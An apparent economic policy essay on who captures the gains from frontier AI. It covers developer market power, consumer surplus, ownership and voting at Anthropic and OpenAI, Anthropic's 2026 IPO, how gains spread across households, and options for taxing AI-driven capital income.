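AI that speeds up AI research could have a larger effect than either. Anthropic tells investors that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this kind of self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Faster research raises profits only if it also widens the gap between companies. If only the leader had such AI, its advantage would erode more slowly (a lower λ in Nordhaus's terms), but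 if several developers had it, each new model would be out of date sooner and λ would rise.

Customers are locked in when switching suppliers would cost them more than it is worth. They may have built their software around one model or trained their staff to use it. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what they paid a year ago, was about 900% in September 2026. These customers are using far more AI, but the figure doesn't measure how hard it would be for them to leave. Anthropic does offer discounts to business customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

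A developer that sells its own applications can also protect its profits by giving rival applications slower or poorer access to its AI model, a practice economists call vertical foreclosure. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models this for OpenAI and finds a quality gap of about 0.20 on the paper's scale, with a range of 0.14 to 0.25. The parameters are illustrative, so the result gives regulators a reason to measure service quality but is not evidence that OpenAI is degrading it.

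Graylin argues that competition will push prices down. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models without paying the developer. He says Chinese companies can make a profit this way because their training costs are a tenth of American ones. He compares the most advanced models to supercars in a world that mostly needs buses and mopeds. If he is right, developers will be able to charge high prices only for the hardest work, and only until open-weight models can do it equally well.

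He also argues that much of the value stays with the businesses that use AI. In a study of 51 successful projects that he co-wrote, the median productivity gain was 71% where AI agents did the work and referred only exceptions to people. He writes that the developer does not collect that gain. However, the study included only successes, and a productivity gain alone does not show how the business and its suppliers divided the money. The business's own customers benefit only if competition makes it lower its prices.

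The accounts give some support to both views. Anthropic attributes a loss of about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters to discounts and lower prices on new models. Without them, revenue would have been about 3.5% higher. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be partly responsible. The loss is small next to the $5.4 billion rise in total revenue, so growing use has so far greatly outweighed falling prices. These figures cover only one company, and price cuts may reflect cheaper computing as well as competition.

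Customers seem willing to switch. Mowshowitz says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, which he links to disappointment in several of its models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls business customers' worries about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far.

Comparable market shares are hard to find, but revenue gives a rough measure. *The Inference Bottleneck* reports that OpenAI was earning $25 billion a year at the end of February 2026 and had 900 million weekly users. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $4.7 billion, an annual rate of $19 billion. Neither company had a monopoly, even before counting Google and the Chinese developers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue also grew twelvefold in the year to September, which would have been difficult if customers could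 not switch providers.

### What users gain

People who use AI tools gain more from them than they pay, if the estimates of consumer surplus are even roughly right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed Americans about what payment they would accept to give up these tools, and estimated that the surplus grew from $116 billion a year in July 2025 to $172 billion in March 2026. Over those eight months, the number of adult users rose by 17 million and the average value per user rose by 27%. The median value rose faster, from $3.40 to $11.40 a month, so the gains spread somewhat beyond the heaviest users.

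Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the economists' earlier estimate of $97 billion in consumer surplus for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. One of the economists, Avinash Collis, compared these figures in a set of slides and concluded that consumers had received about 93% of the welfare gains from generative AI.

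That percentage is less reliable than it looks. It treats developers' revenue as their gain, but most of that revenue goes on costs, and developers were losing money. Correcting for this should make consumers' share even higher. Including the profits of Nvidia and the cloud providers, which the comparison leaves out, would lower it. The $97 billion estimate also comes from multiplying 82.3 million users in 2024 by $98 a month, the average from the survey of July 2025, and people may have valued the weaker tools of 2024 less.

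The method is a poor guide to what a company could charge, because people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to obtain it. Taken literally, the answers imply that a monopolist with a single price would earn more at $500 a month than at $11.40. About 12% of users refused $500 to give up AI, and charging them that much each month would bring in roughly $83 billion a year, against $8 billion from the half of users who value AI at $11.40 or more. The higher price would shut out nearly nine-tenths of present users. Either the highest answers are exaggerated or competition is currently worth a great deal to ordinary users.

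The survey also asks about losing every AI tool at once. Losing only Claude or only ChatGPT would matter much less to someone who could switch to the other, and this limits the price each company can charge. The survey covers individuals, whereas about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Nobody has a similar estimate of how much those businesses and their customers gain.

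### Two markets with the same total value

Imagine two countries, each with 10 million people who use an AI assistant worth $100 a month to each of them. Providing it costs $20 a month per user, including training and a normal return for investors. In one country, many developers compete and the price falls to $20. In the other, a single developer charges $90.

| Dollars per user per month | Competitive market | Monopolised market |
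|---|---|---|
| Value to the user | 100 | 100 |
| Price | 20 | 90 |
| Consumer surplus | 80 | 10 |
| Rent for the developer's owners | 0 | 70 |
| **Total gain** | **80** | **80** |

Each country gains $9.6 billion a year. Users get all of it under competition but only $1.2 billion under monopoly, where the developer's shareholders get the other $8.4 billion before tax. A user who also owned an average stake in the monopoly would be no worse off than under competition, so the difference matters most where few people own shares.

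The totals match only because everyone values the assistant equally. Suppose half of the users valued it at $40 instead. A monopolist that had to charge everyone the same price would then choose $100, because a profit of $80 from each of 5 million people is more than $20 from each of 10 million. The other 5 million would go without the assistant, even though it is worth more to them than it costs to provide, and the country would lose a fifth of the possible gain.

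Competition between developers also does not guarantee that users benefit. In the earlier case where everyone values the assistant at $100, suppose that many developers compete but all depend on one chip designer, which adds $60 a month to their costs. The price is now $80, so users keep $20, the chip designer's owners collect $60 and the developers earn no rent. Nvidia's 56% profit margin and Anthropic's operating loss slightly resemble this case. However, Nvidia faces rival chips from Google and Amazon, and a developer can make a loss without being in a competitive market if it spends heavily on future models.

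## Who owns the AI companies

The profit that an AI developer keeps belongs to its shareholders, but they may wait years to receive any of it. The company can reinvest the money, and shareholders then gain only if their shares rise in value. They may have no say in whether it reinvests. At the leading developers, the people in control have a claim on less than half of the profits, and some of the largest investors cannot vote.

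| Company | Large claims on profits | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, seven founders about 12.5% together | Founders have 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects most directors |
| OpenAI (October 2025) | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26% | The foundation appoints the directors |
| Alphabet (2025) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin just over a tenth together | Page and Brin have just over half the votes |
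| Meta (2025) | Mark Zuckerberg about 13% | Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes |
| SpaceX (before it bought xAI in February 2026) | Elon Musk about 42% | Musk had about 79% of the votes |

The founders of Meta and of Alphabet, Google's parent company, also hold shares with ten votes each, while an ordinary class A share has one. Alphabet's class C shares have none. AI is only one part of these two companies and of SpaceX, so an investor who wants to own part of Google's Gemini models has to buy into a search and advertising business too.

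OpenAI is different because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Microsoft received a slightly larger stake than the foundation but has far less power over the company. Employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. The restructuring also removed the caps on earlier investors' returns. The foundation also holds a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

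Those stakes have probably shrunk. In March 2026 OpenAI completed a funding round with $122 billion in commitments, which valued the company at $852 billion including the new money. Most of the commitments came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. If the foundation and Microsoft bought none of the new shares, the round would cut their stakes to about 22% and 23% of a more valuable company once all the money had arrived.

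Anthropic went public before OpenAI. *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, describes Anthropic as the first listed company whose main business is developing the most advanced AI models.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share. The company sold 1.10 billion shares and existing holders sold another 24 million, for about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

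Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) notes that the value usually given for the company, about $1.5 trillion, is fully diluted. It includes shares that do not exist yet but that employees and lenders have a right to obtain. Amazon's 14.6% stake is a percentage of existing shares only. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes that percentage, and Amazon's holding of 1.94 billion shares, from the final prospectus. The two figures imply about 13.3 billion existing shares, worth $1.1 trillion at the offer price. Amazon's stake was therefore worth $161 billion, not the $219 billion that 14.6% of $1.5 trillion would suggest.

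Most of the difference between the two values comes from Anthropic's staff and from Amazon. Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Amazon can get about 1.5 billion more shares by converting loans. The next table is a rough estimate of who would own Anthropic if everyone used these rights. It assumes that the employee figures exclude all of the founders' shares.

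| Holder | Shares (billions) | Part of the fully diluted company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, with all its loans converted | 3.5 | 19% |
| Google | 1.8 | 10% |
| Seven founders | 1.7 | 9% |
| Employees' options and awards | 2.9 | 16% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.1 | 6% |
| The other six suppliers' November purchases | 0.2 | 1% |
| Everyone else, mainly earlier investors | 6.9 | 38% |

Amazon did so well because of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the notes Amazon bought in 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share. At the lower price, every $1,000 lent converts into 478 shares, worth almost $40,000 at the offer price. The other shareholders bear the cost, because their stakes shrink when the new shares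 are issued. Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion accounting loss at Anthropic to the growth of its debt to noteholders as the shares became more valuable.

Lichtenberg estimates that Amazon and Google have a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion on the roughly $51 billion they invested in Anthropic. Both also rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and offer their own competing models. Anthropic warns investors that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to foresee. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, has renewed her criticism of them.

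The suppliers had also already promised some of their $26 billion. Zinner (2026) calculates in *Anthropic After the IPO* that purchases by Google and the chip designer AMD turned $12.5 billion of earlier conditional financing into cash and reduced what Anthropic can draw from them later by the same amount. The private sale is therefore weaker evidence of new demand for the shares than its size suggests.

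### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's five classes of shares, only two of which carry a claim on profits.

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as class A | None, except where the law requires it |
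| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | A few specific matters |

Zinner explains that the general vote fills three of the seven board seats and the trust fills the other four. The founders' single class F share is enough to decide all three general seats, so even someone who bought every share in the public offering could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. Amazon and Google gave up their votes on class N shares, although these generally become voting class A shares if the owner sells them to an unconnected buyer.

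The trust has places for five trustees, who must have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote, so shareholders have no direct influence over them. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough founders have left.

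This affects how much profit there is and when shareholders receive it more than how they divide it. Neither the founders nor the trust can use their special shares to collect a larger dividend, because every A or N share has the same claim. But directors decide whether to pay dividends, how many new shares to issue, and how much profit to give up for safety or another public purpose. Mowshowitz expects no dividends, so for now shareholders can turn their gains into cash only by selling shares.

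A supplier without votes can still have considerable power. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### From companies to households

A company that owns shares in another company passes the gain on to its own shareholders. Suppose a worker has $50,000 in a fund that tracks a broad US stock index, and the fund has 4% of its money in Amazon. If Amazon is worth $2.5 trillion, its Anthropic shares make up about 6.4% of its value. The worker then owns $2,000 of Amazon and, through it, about $130 of Anthropic.

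The worker could benefit from Anthropic's rising value while it was still private by owning shares in Amazon or Alphabet. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's stakes in private companies added $62.9 billion to its accounts between January and September 2026, and that Anthropic accounted for most of that. Alphabet's unrealised gain on its own stake was $117 billion.

Pension funds also own AI shares on behalf of households, but households do not always receive the gains. In a defined contribution plan, such as an American 401(k), savers own the investments, so a rise in AI shares makes their pensions bigger. A traditional defined benefit plan promises a pension based on salary and years of service. If its investments do well, retirees usually receive the same pension, and the employer, or the taxpayers who fund a public employer, can pay less into the plan.

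Mutual funds, pension plans, foreign governments and wealthy families can also buy stakes in AI companies through private funding rounds. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led one of Anthropic's rounds with the American fund manager Capital Group and several others. GIC's share of any gain goes to Singapore, while an American household might benefit through one of Capital Group's mutual funds.

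Employees and founders have a much more direct claim. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, gives an estimate of $232 billion for the staff's holdings, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. A typical employee has less, because early recruits hold far more than recent ones and former employees probably own some of the total. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million each. Each of the seven founders has shares worth about $20 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, though all have pledged to give most of theirs away. One of them, the chief executive Dario Amodei, has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

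The best regular figures for the United States as a whole are the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which combine national totals with a detailed survey of household finances. In 2025, the richest 1% of households by wealth held about 50% of company shares and mutual funds, the next 9% held 37%, the next 40% held 12% and the bottom half held 1%. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, 58% of families owned some shares, mostly through retirement accounts and funds, but most of them owned little.

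Suppose that AI companies' shares rise by $1 trillion, that the whole gain goes to American households, and that each group receives it in proportion to the shares it already holds. With 134 million households, the result would be:

| Households, by wealth | Share of equities | Gain for the group | Average gain per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% | $500 billion | $373,000 |
| Next 9% | 37% | $370 billion | $31,000 |
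| Next 40% | 12% | $120 billion | $2,200 |
| Bottom half | 1% | $10 billion | $150 |

The average household in the richest 1% gains 2,500 times as much as the average household in the bottom half. Households would share the losses from a $1 trillion fall in the same proportions, at least before any effect on jobs.

The example probably understates what households in the middle receive, because the Federal Reserve counts 401(k) accounts as pensions rather than as shares. If a quarter of the gain went through such accounts and half of that quarter reached the next 40% of households, their average gain would rise from $2,200 to about $4,000. The estimate for the bottom half would change little, since few of those households have large retirement savings.

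Other simplifications could make the figures too high or too low. Foreigners own a substantial part of the American stock market, and if a fifth of the gain went abroad, every figure in the last column would fall by a fifth. AI shares may make up more of wealthy investors' portfolios than of the average portfolio, or less if those investors have sold to avoid the risk. The figures are also averages, and gains would vary within each group. Many households in the bottom half own no shares and would receive nothing, while the richest 1% includes both a founder with $20 billion and a family that only just qualifies.

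### Gains made before a company is listed

The largest omission is the rise in a company's value while it is still private. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, nearly 16 times as much. The offer price six months later raised that by about another 55%. Shareholders' returns were lower than these multiples, because part of each increase was new money from investors. Even so, most of the growth came before the public could buy shares.

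Sound Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, put in $435 million and had a stake worth about $7 billion at the listing, 16 times as much. Someone who paid $83 would do equally well only if Anthropic came to be worth about $24 trillion, nearly five times the value of Apple, the most valuable company on Fore's list. Amazon, by contrast, was worth less than half a billion dollars when it listed in 1997, so its public shareholders received almost all of its later growth.

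American law is one reason small savers miss these early gains. Private companies mostly sell shares to accredited investors. An individual usually qualifies with an income above $200,000 a year or more than $1 million in wealth, not counting their home. The rule protects people from risky investments they have little information about, and most start-ups do far worse than Anthropic.

In the trillion-dollar example, most households gain far less if the company's value rises before it lists its shares. Suppose a private AI company gains $1 trillion in value and its ownership is split roughly as in the fully diluted estimate for Anthropic. About 29% of the gain, or $290 billion, reaches the stock market through Amazon and Alphabet. If households share that amount in the same proportions as before, the bottom half gets an average of $43 instead of $150, and the next 40% gets $650 instead of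 $2,200. Founders and staff receive about $250 billion, an average of $47 million for each of 5,300 people.

The rest goes to other investors, and some of it would reach ordinary households through pension and mutual funds. The $43 is therefore too low, but nobody outside the investment firms can easily say by how much. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, none with more than 5%. Most of these firms do not publicly disclose whose money they manage.

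### Does listing widen ownership?

A listing allows anyone with a brokerage account to buy shares, but Anthropic's offering came to only about 8% of its existing shares. The company considered reserving up to 20% of the offering for individuals (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*). Individuals reportedly received about 15%, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026, *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*). That amounts to a little over 1% of the company.

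Who received shares at the offer price also mattered, because the price jumped as soon as trading began. Investors who bought at $83 had a combined paper gain of about $16 billion by the end of the first day, when the shares closed at $97.17. More than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that applied received nothing, 中财网 reports, and European investors did especially badly. Every customer of the brokerage Robinhood who wanted Anthropic stock got at least one share, and each share gained about $14 on the first day.

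People who bought in the market instead could easily lose money. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.91, a fall of 20%. Individual investors traded an estimated $700 million to $800 million of Anthropic stock on the first day, but they bought only $50 million to $60 million more than they sold, so as a group they ended up owning little more of the company than before.

Only about 2% of the money from the offering went to existing shareholders. The founders each sold about 3.4 million shares, which together made up essentially all of the existing shares on sale. Before the listing, David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs called it a way for Wall Street to cash out, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. His criticism may fit the following months better. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first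 day and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results.

Those later sales could make ownership much broader. Index funds buy a company's shares once their index includes the company, and many indexes weight it by only the shares that are free to trade. As employees and early investors sell, that weight grows and the funds buy more, so shares would pass from a few thousand people to millions of savers.

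However, the sellers would keep the gains they had already made. If an employee sells $10 million of shares to an index fund, the fund's savers pay full price and become richer only if the shares keep rising. Savers would share any later gain roughly in line with current stock ownership, so the richest tenth of households would get most of it.

Anthropic's public offering gave the public a claim on the profits but did not spread control. Immediately before the offering completed, the company created the founders' class F share, which increased their voting power.

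## What governments collect in tax

The US federal government gets most of its revenue by taxing work. In the first ten months of fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, it collected $4,485 billion in total, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

| Source | Billions of dollars | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,369 | 53% |
| Social insurance, mainly payroll taxes | 1,523 | 34% |
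| Corporate income tax | 293 | 7% |
| Customs duties | 154 | 3% |
| Excise, estate and gift taxes, and other receipts | 147 | 3% |

Payroll taxes apply only to earnings from work. Individual income tax also applies to dividends, capital gains and some business profits, but most of the income it taxes is wages. The corporate tax, which AI companies pay on their profits, supplies 7 cents of each tax dollar collected.

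An unmarried employee who earns $100,000 and has no unusual deductions pays about $13,000 in federal income tax, and she and her employer together pay $15,300 in payroll taxes. If software takes over her job at no cost, the employer saves $107,650, including its half of the payroll taxes, and owes 21% of that in corporate tax, or about $22,600. The federal government then collects nearly $6,000 less, before paying her any benefits. Taxes on the shareholders could make up the difference, but many shareholders owe little or nothing.

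RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* concludes that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. But in the example, a rate of 26% would be enough. Doubling would come closer to matching the top rate on wages, which is 40.8%.

A sudden collapse in revenue is unlikely. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year to cut tax revenue at all, and that economic growth would make up the loss the year after. But public spending usually grows with the economy, so revenue can rise every year and still fall further behind spending. ITIF's figures imply that each percentage point of income that moves from labour to capital costs the government about $40 billion a year.

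Faster growth from AI may not help the federal budget much. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue in 2030 by up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The projected deficit for that year is $2.2 trillion, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The revenue gain is small partly because more of the income would go to capital, which is taxed less than labor.

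### Following $100 of profit

The US taxes company profits once at the company and again when they reach a shareholder. An AI company with $100 of taxable profit pays $21 in corporate tax. If it pays out the other $79 as a dividend, a shareholder in the top bracket owes 23.8% of that, or $18.80. The government collects $39.80 in all, almost as much as the $40.80 it would take from $100 of wages at the top rate.

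Most profit doesn't take this route. The table shows what happens to $100 of profit in other cases, before the company deducts past losses or the cost of new equipment. It leaves out state taxes.

| What happens to the $100 | Corporate tax | Shareholder's tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend to a top-rate taxable shareholder | $21.00 | $18.80 | $39.80 |
| Dividend to a charity or retirement fund | $21.00 | 0 | $21.00 |
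| Company keeps the money; shareholder sells after 20 years | $21.00 | $18.80, worth about $7.10 today | $28.10 |
| Company keeps the money; shareholder dies owning the shares | $21.00 | 0 | $21.00 |
| Same, but the company also has large past losses | $4.20 | 0 | $4.20 |
| Company spends all of it on servers | 0 for now | 0 for now | 0 for now |

The third row assumes that the $79 raises the value of the shares by the same amount. Shareholders owe no tax on the gain until they sell, and at 5% interest, a tax bill of $18.80 due in 20 years is equivalent to one of about $7.10 today. Shareholders who need cash in the meantime can borrow against their shares.

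If shareholders keep their shares until they die, nobody pays capital gains tax on the increase in value up to then. The Financial Times' *In the age of AI, the US must rethink the taxation* gives the example of a share bought for $10 that is worth $100 when its owner dies. The heirs are taxed as if they had paid $100 for it, so nobody owes capital gains tax on the $90. A very large estate may owe estate tax instead, but estate and gift taxes together bring in less than 1% of federal receipts. Giving shares to charity also avoids capital gains tax, which matters for Anthropic's founders because they have pledged to give most of theirs away.

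Many shareholders don't pay the second tax. Steven Rosenthal and Lydia Austin estimated in 2016 that taxable accounts held about 24% of US company stock, down from about 84% in 1965. Retirement accounts, foreign investors and nonprofits held most of the rest. If AI companies paid out all their profits and 24% went to shareholders who pay the top rate, the second tax would raise $4.50 per $100 of profit instead of $18.80. The $4.50 is slightly too low, because the US withholds some tax from foreigners' dividends and taxes withdrawals from many retirement accounts.

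A US company can carry past losses forward indefinitely and use them to offset up to 80% of its taxable profit in a later year, which reduces its corporate tax. This is reasonable for a business that loses money for years before it succeeds, since its total profit over its lifetime is smaller than the combined profit of its good years. An AI developer could therefore report large profits for some time before it pays much tax.

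Write-offs can postpone the tax further. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment and domestic research in the year they pay for it. A company that earns $100 and spends $100 on servers has no taxable profit that year. But it can't deduct the cost of those servers again, so the tax eventually comes due unless the company keeps buying equipment.

When a company can write off an investment immediately, the government in effect shares both the cost and the return. Suppose a company taxed at 21% spends $100 on servers that bring in $110 a year later, and the normal return is 10%. The write-off saves the company $21 in tax now, and it pays $23.10 next year, which is worth $21 today, so the government gains nothing. If the servers bring in $150 instead, next year's tax is $31.50, and the government gains. The corporate tax therefore falls only on the return above normal,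 which is called economic rent. If the company borrows to buy the servers, it can usually deduct the interest as well, and the tax system can then subsidize an investment that earns only the normal return.

The largest technology companies were already paying less than 21% before the 2025 law. Income tax expense was 16% of worldwide pre-tax profit at Alphabet and 12% at Meta in 2024, and 13% at Nvidia in the year to January 2025, according to their annual reports. These figures include foreign taxes and taxes due in later years. Corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 compared with a year earlier (The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026)). The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) shows that income and payroll taxes rose over much of the same period. The new write-offs probably explain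 a good part of the difference. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it had little or no profit to tax.

AI companies' employees are a partial exception, because the government treats much of their stock as pay. If Anthropic's staff exercised all their options at the offer price of $83, they would gain about $144 billion. If all of that counted as wages, they would owe about $59 billion at the top rate. But Anthropic could deduct the $144 billion, which would eventually save it $30 billion in corporate tax. Some options are taxed more lightly, so the actual sums are probably smaller.

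Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, combine these effects into one tax rate for the income that AI brings to capital owners. New investment that earns only a normal return is taxed at about 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings. Existing assets and above-normal profits are taxed at about 28%, which reflects their estimate that the effective tax on capital gains is only 9%. They assume that half of AI's capital income comes from new investment earning a normal return and half from existing assets and above-normal profits. After an allowance for evasion, the combined rate is 15%. By comparison, the average federal tax rate on the richest fifth of households is 25.9%.

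In the economists' most extreme scenario, productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. After 30 years, federal debt is then 49 points below the official projection of 175% of GDP. If the extra income were taxed at the 25.9% rate instead, debt would be 94 points below the projection, and lower than it is now. Even the smaller improvement may not happen. In the mildest scenario, higher revenue accounts for only 2 points of a 39-point fall in debt, while 30 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, which voters might not accept.

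The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* concludes from these results that how the US taxes capital matters more than whether it has a special tax on AI. ITEP's *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026) lists higher taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations among its options. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that existing taxes already reach AI, citing Loudoun County, Virginia, which lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because of revenue from data centres. Property tax has the advantage that a data centre owes it even in a year without profits.

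### From taxing work to taxing spending

If work earned only a small part of national income, higher taxes on wages could not fill the gap. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labour can raise as a share of output:

$$\frac{R_{max}}{Y} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the most a tax on wages can raise is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 10% when it is 10%. American taxes come to about 25% of GDP. A tax on wages could not raise that much if labour's share fell below 29%, and even at 29% the rate would have to be nearly 88%. The government would need other taxes long before labour's share fell that far.

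Korinek and Lockwood divide the transition into two stages. In the first, AI does more and more of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces, and the main tax should be on consumption. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption, and the government has to tax capital directly.

The argument for a consumption tax is that it reaches money from any source. With a 25% tax on top of prices, someone with $125 can buy $100 of goods, so the tax takes a fifth of what they spend, whether they earned the money or sold shares to get it. In the economists' model, a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth.

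A tax on capital income also reaches the rich, but it takes a larger share of people's savings the longer they save. Someone who saves $100 at 5% has $432 after 30 years. If the government takes 30% of the return every year, they have $281, or 35% less. Someone who saves for one year has 1.4% less. A constant consumption tax takes the same fraction whenever people spend, so it gives them no reason to save less. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, replacing a tax on the normal return to capital with a consumption tax can make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

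A flat consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poorer households, because they spend a larger share of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood offset this with an equal government payment to everyone. When there is no labour income left, a high enough consumption tax could in theory bring everyone close to equal consumption without discouraging investment. In practice, very high rates would lead people to smuggle goods, evade the tax or make things at home to avoid it. If these problems limited the rate, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on capital income, even though it slows growth.

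Moving to taxes on consumption would be a large change for the US, which has no national sales tax. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all American tax revenue from consumption would require a rate of about 37.5%. Retired people who had already paid income tax on their savings would be taxed again when they spent them. Most other rich countries already have a value-added tax, so for them the first stage would mean raising an existing tax.

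A more basic difficulty with consumption taxes is that the richest people spend very little of their wealth. A founder with $20 billion who buys $20 million of goods a year would pay $5 million under a 25% consumption tax, or 0.025% of the fortune. In the first-stage model, this only postpones the tax, because wealth is useless to its owner until someone spends it. But shares also give their owners influence, and some fortunes will keep growing for generations. Korinek and Lockwood include this case in their second stage. It requires only a few owners who already have everything they want and reinvest the rest, and it can happen while humans still control AI systems. Brookings notes that AI companies that reinvest most of their surplus might also report little taxable profit under the current system.

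The economists compare taxing this capital to harvesting from a growing tree. If the government takes more this year, people can consume more now, but there is less capital to tax later. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate is:

$$\tau_K^{*} = 1-\beta$$

β is the weight that people give to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's. If it is 0.96, the best rate is 4% a year. The tax applies to the capital itself as well as its return, so it resembles a wealth tax. Suppose AI capital worth $100 grows to $120 in a year. The government takes $4.80, which is 24% of the return, and $115.20 remains to grow.

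The 4% rate depends on how people are assumed to trade off the present and the future. If they care more about sharing the gains evenly over time, fast growth is a reason to tax more now, because later generations will be rich anyway. Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11% in one such case, also with capital that grows by 20% a year. The higher rate would bring in $12.70 in the first year instead of $4.80, but after about 14 years the lower rate would raise more each year.

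### Comparing the taxes

Proposals for taxing AI differ mainly in whether they apply to owners, equipment or use.

| Tax | What it applies to | Who would probably bear it | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Profits, dividends, interest and capital gains | Owners at first; workers too if investment falls | Delaying sales, borrowing, moving profits abroad |
| Wealth | The value of what people own, each year | Wealthy owners, even those with no cash income | Undervaluing private companies, moving abroad |
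| Excess profits | Profit above a normal return | Shareholders of companies with little competition | Inflating costs, moving profits abroad |
| Compute | AI chips or data centre capacity | Data centre owners, then developers and their customers | Building data centres in other countries |
| Robots | Owning or operating robots | Companies that use robots, and their customers | Classifying robots as ordinary machines |
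| Tokens | Text or data that AI models process | Users if developers compete; otherwise partly developers | Running open-weight models privately, using foreign services |

A 2% wealth tax would collect $400 million a year from a founder with $20 billion of shares, who currently owes nothing on them until they sell. The tax requires a reliable valuation, which can be difficult even for listed companies when prices move as fast as Anthropic's did after its listing. A wealth tax also falls most heavily on ordinary investments, because a 2% tax takes half of a 4% return but only a tenth of a 20% return.

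Economists like taxes on excess profits because taxing profit beyond what a company needed to justify an investment doesn't discourage the investment. But Korinek and Lockwood warn that a high return may simply be the reward for taking a risk. Suppose ten AI start-ups each spend $10 billion, nine of them fail, and the tenth returns $120 billion. Together, the investors gain 20%. If the government takes half of the winner's $110 billion gain, they lose 35% overall and might not invest next time. If the government also refunds half of the other nine's losses, the investors gain 10%, but few governments would want to pay $45 billion to the backers of failed AI companies.

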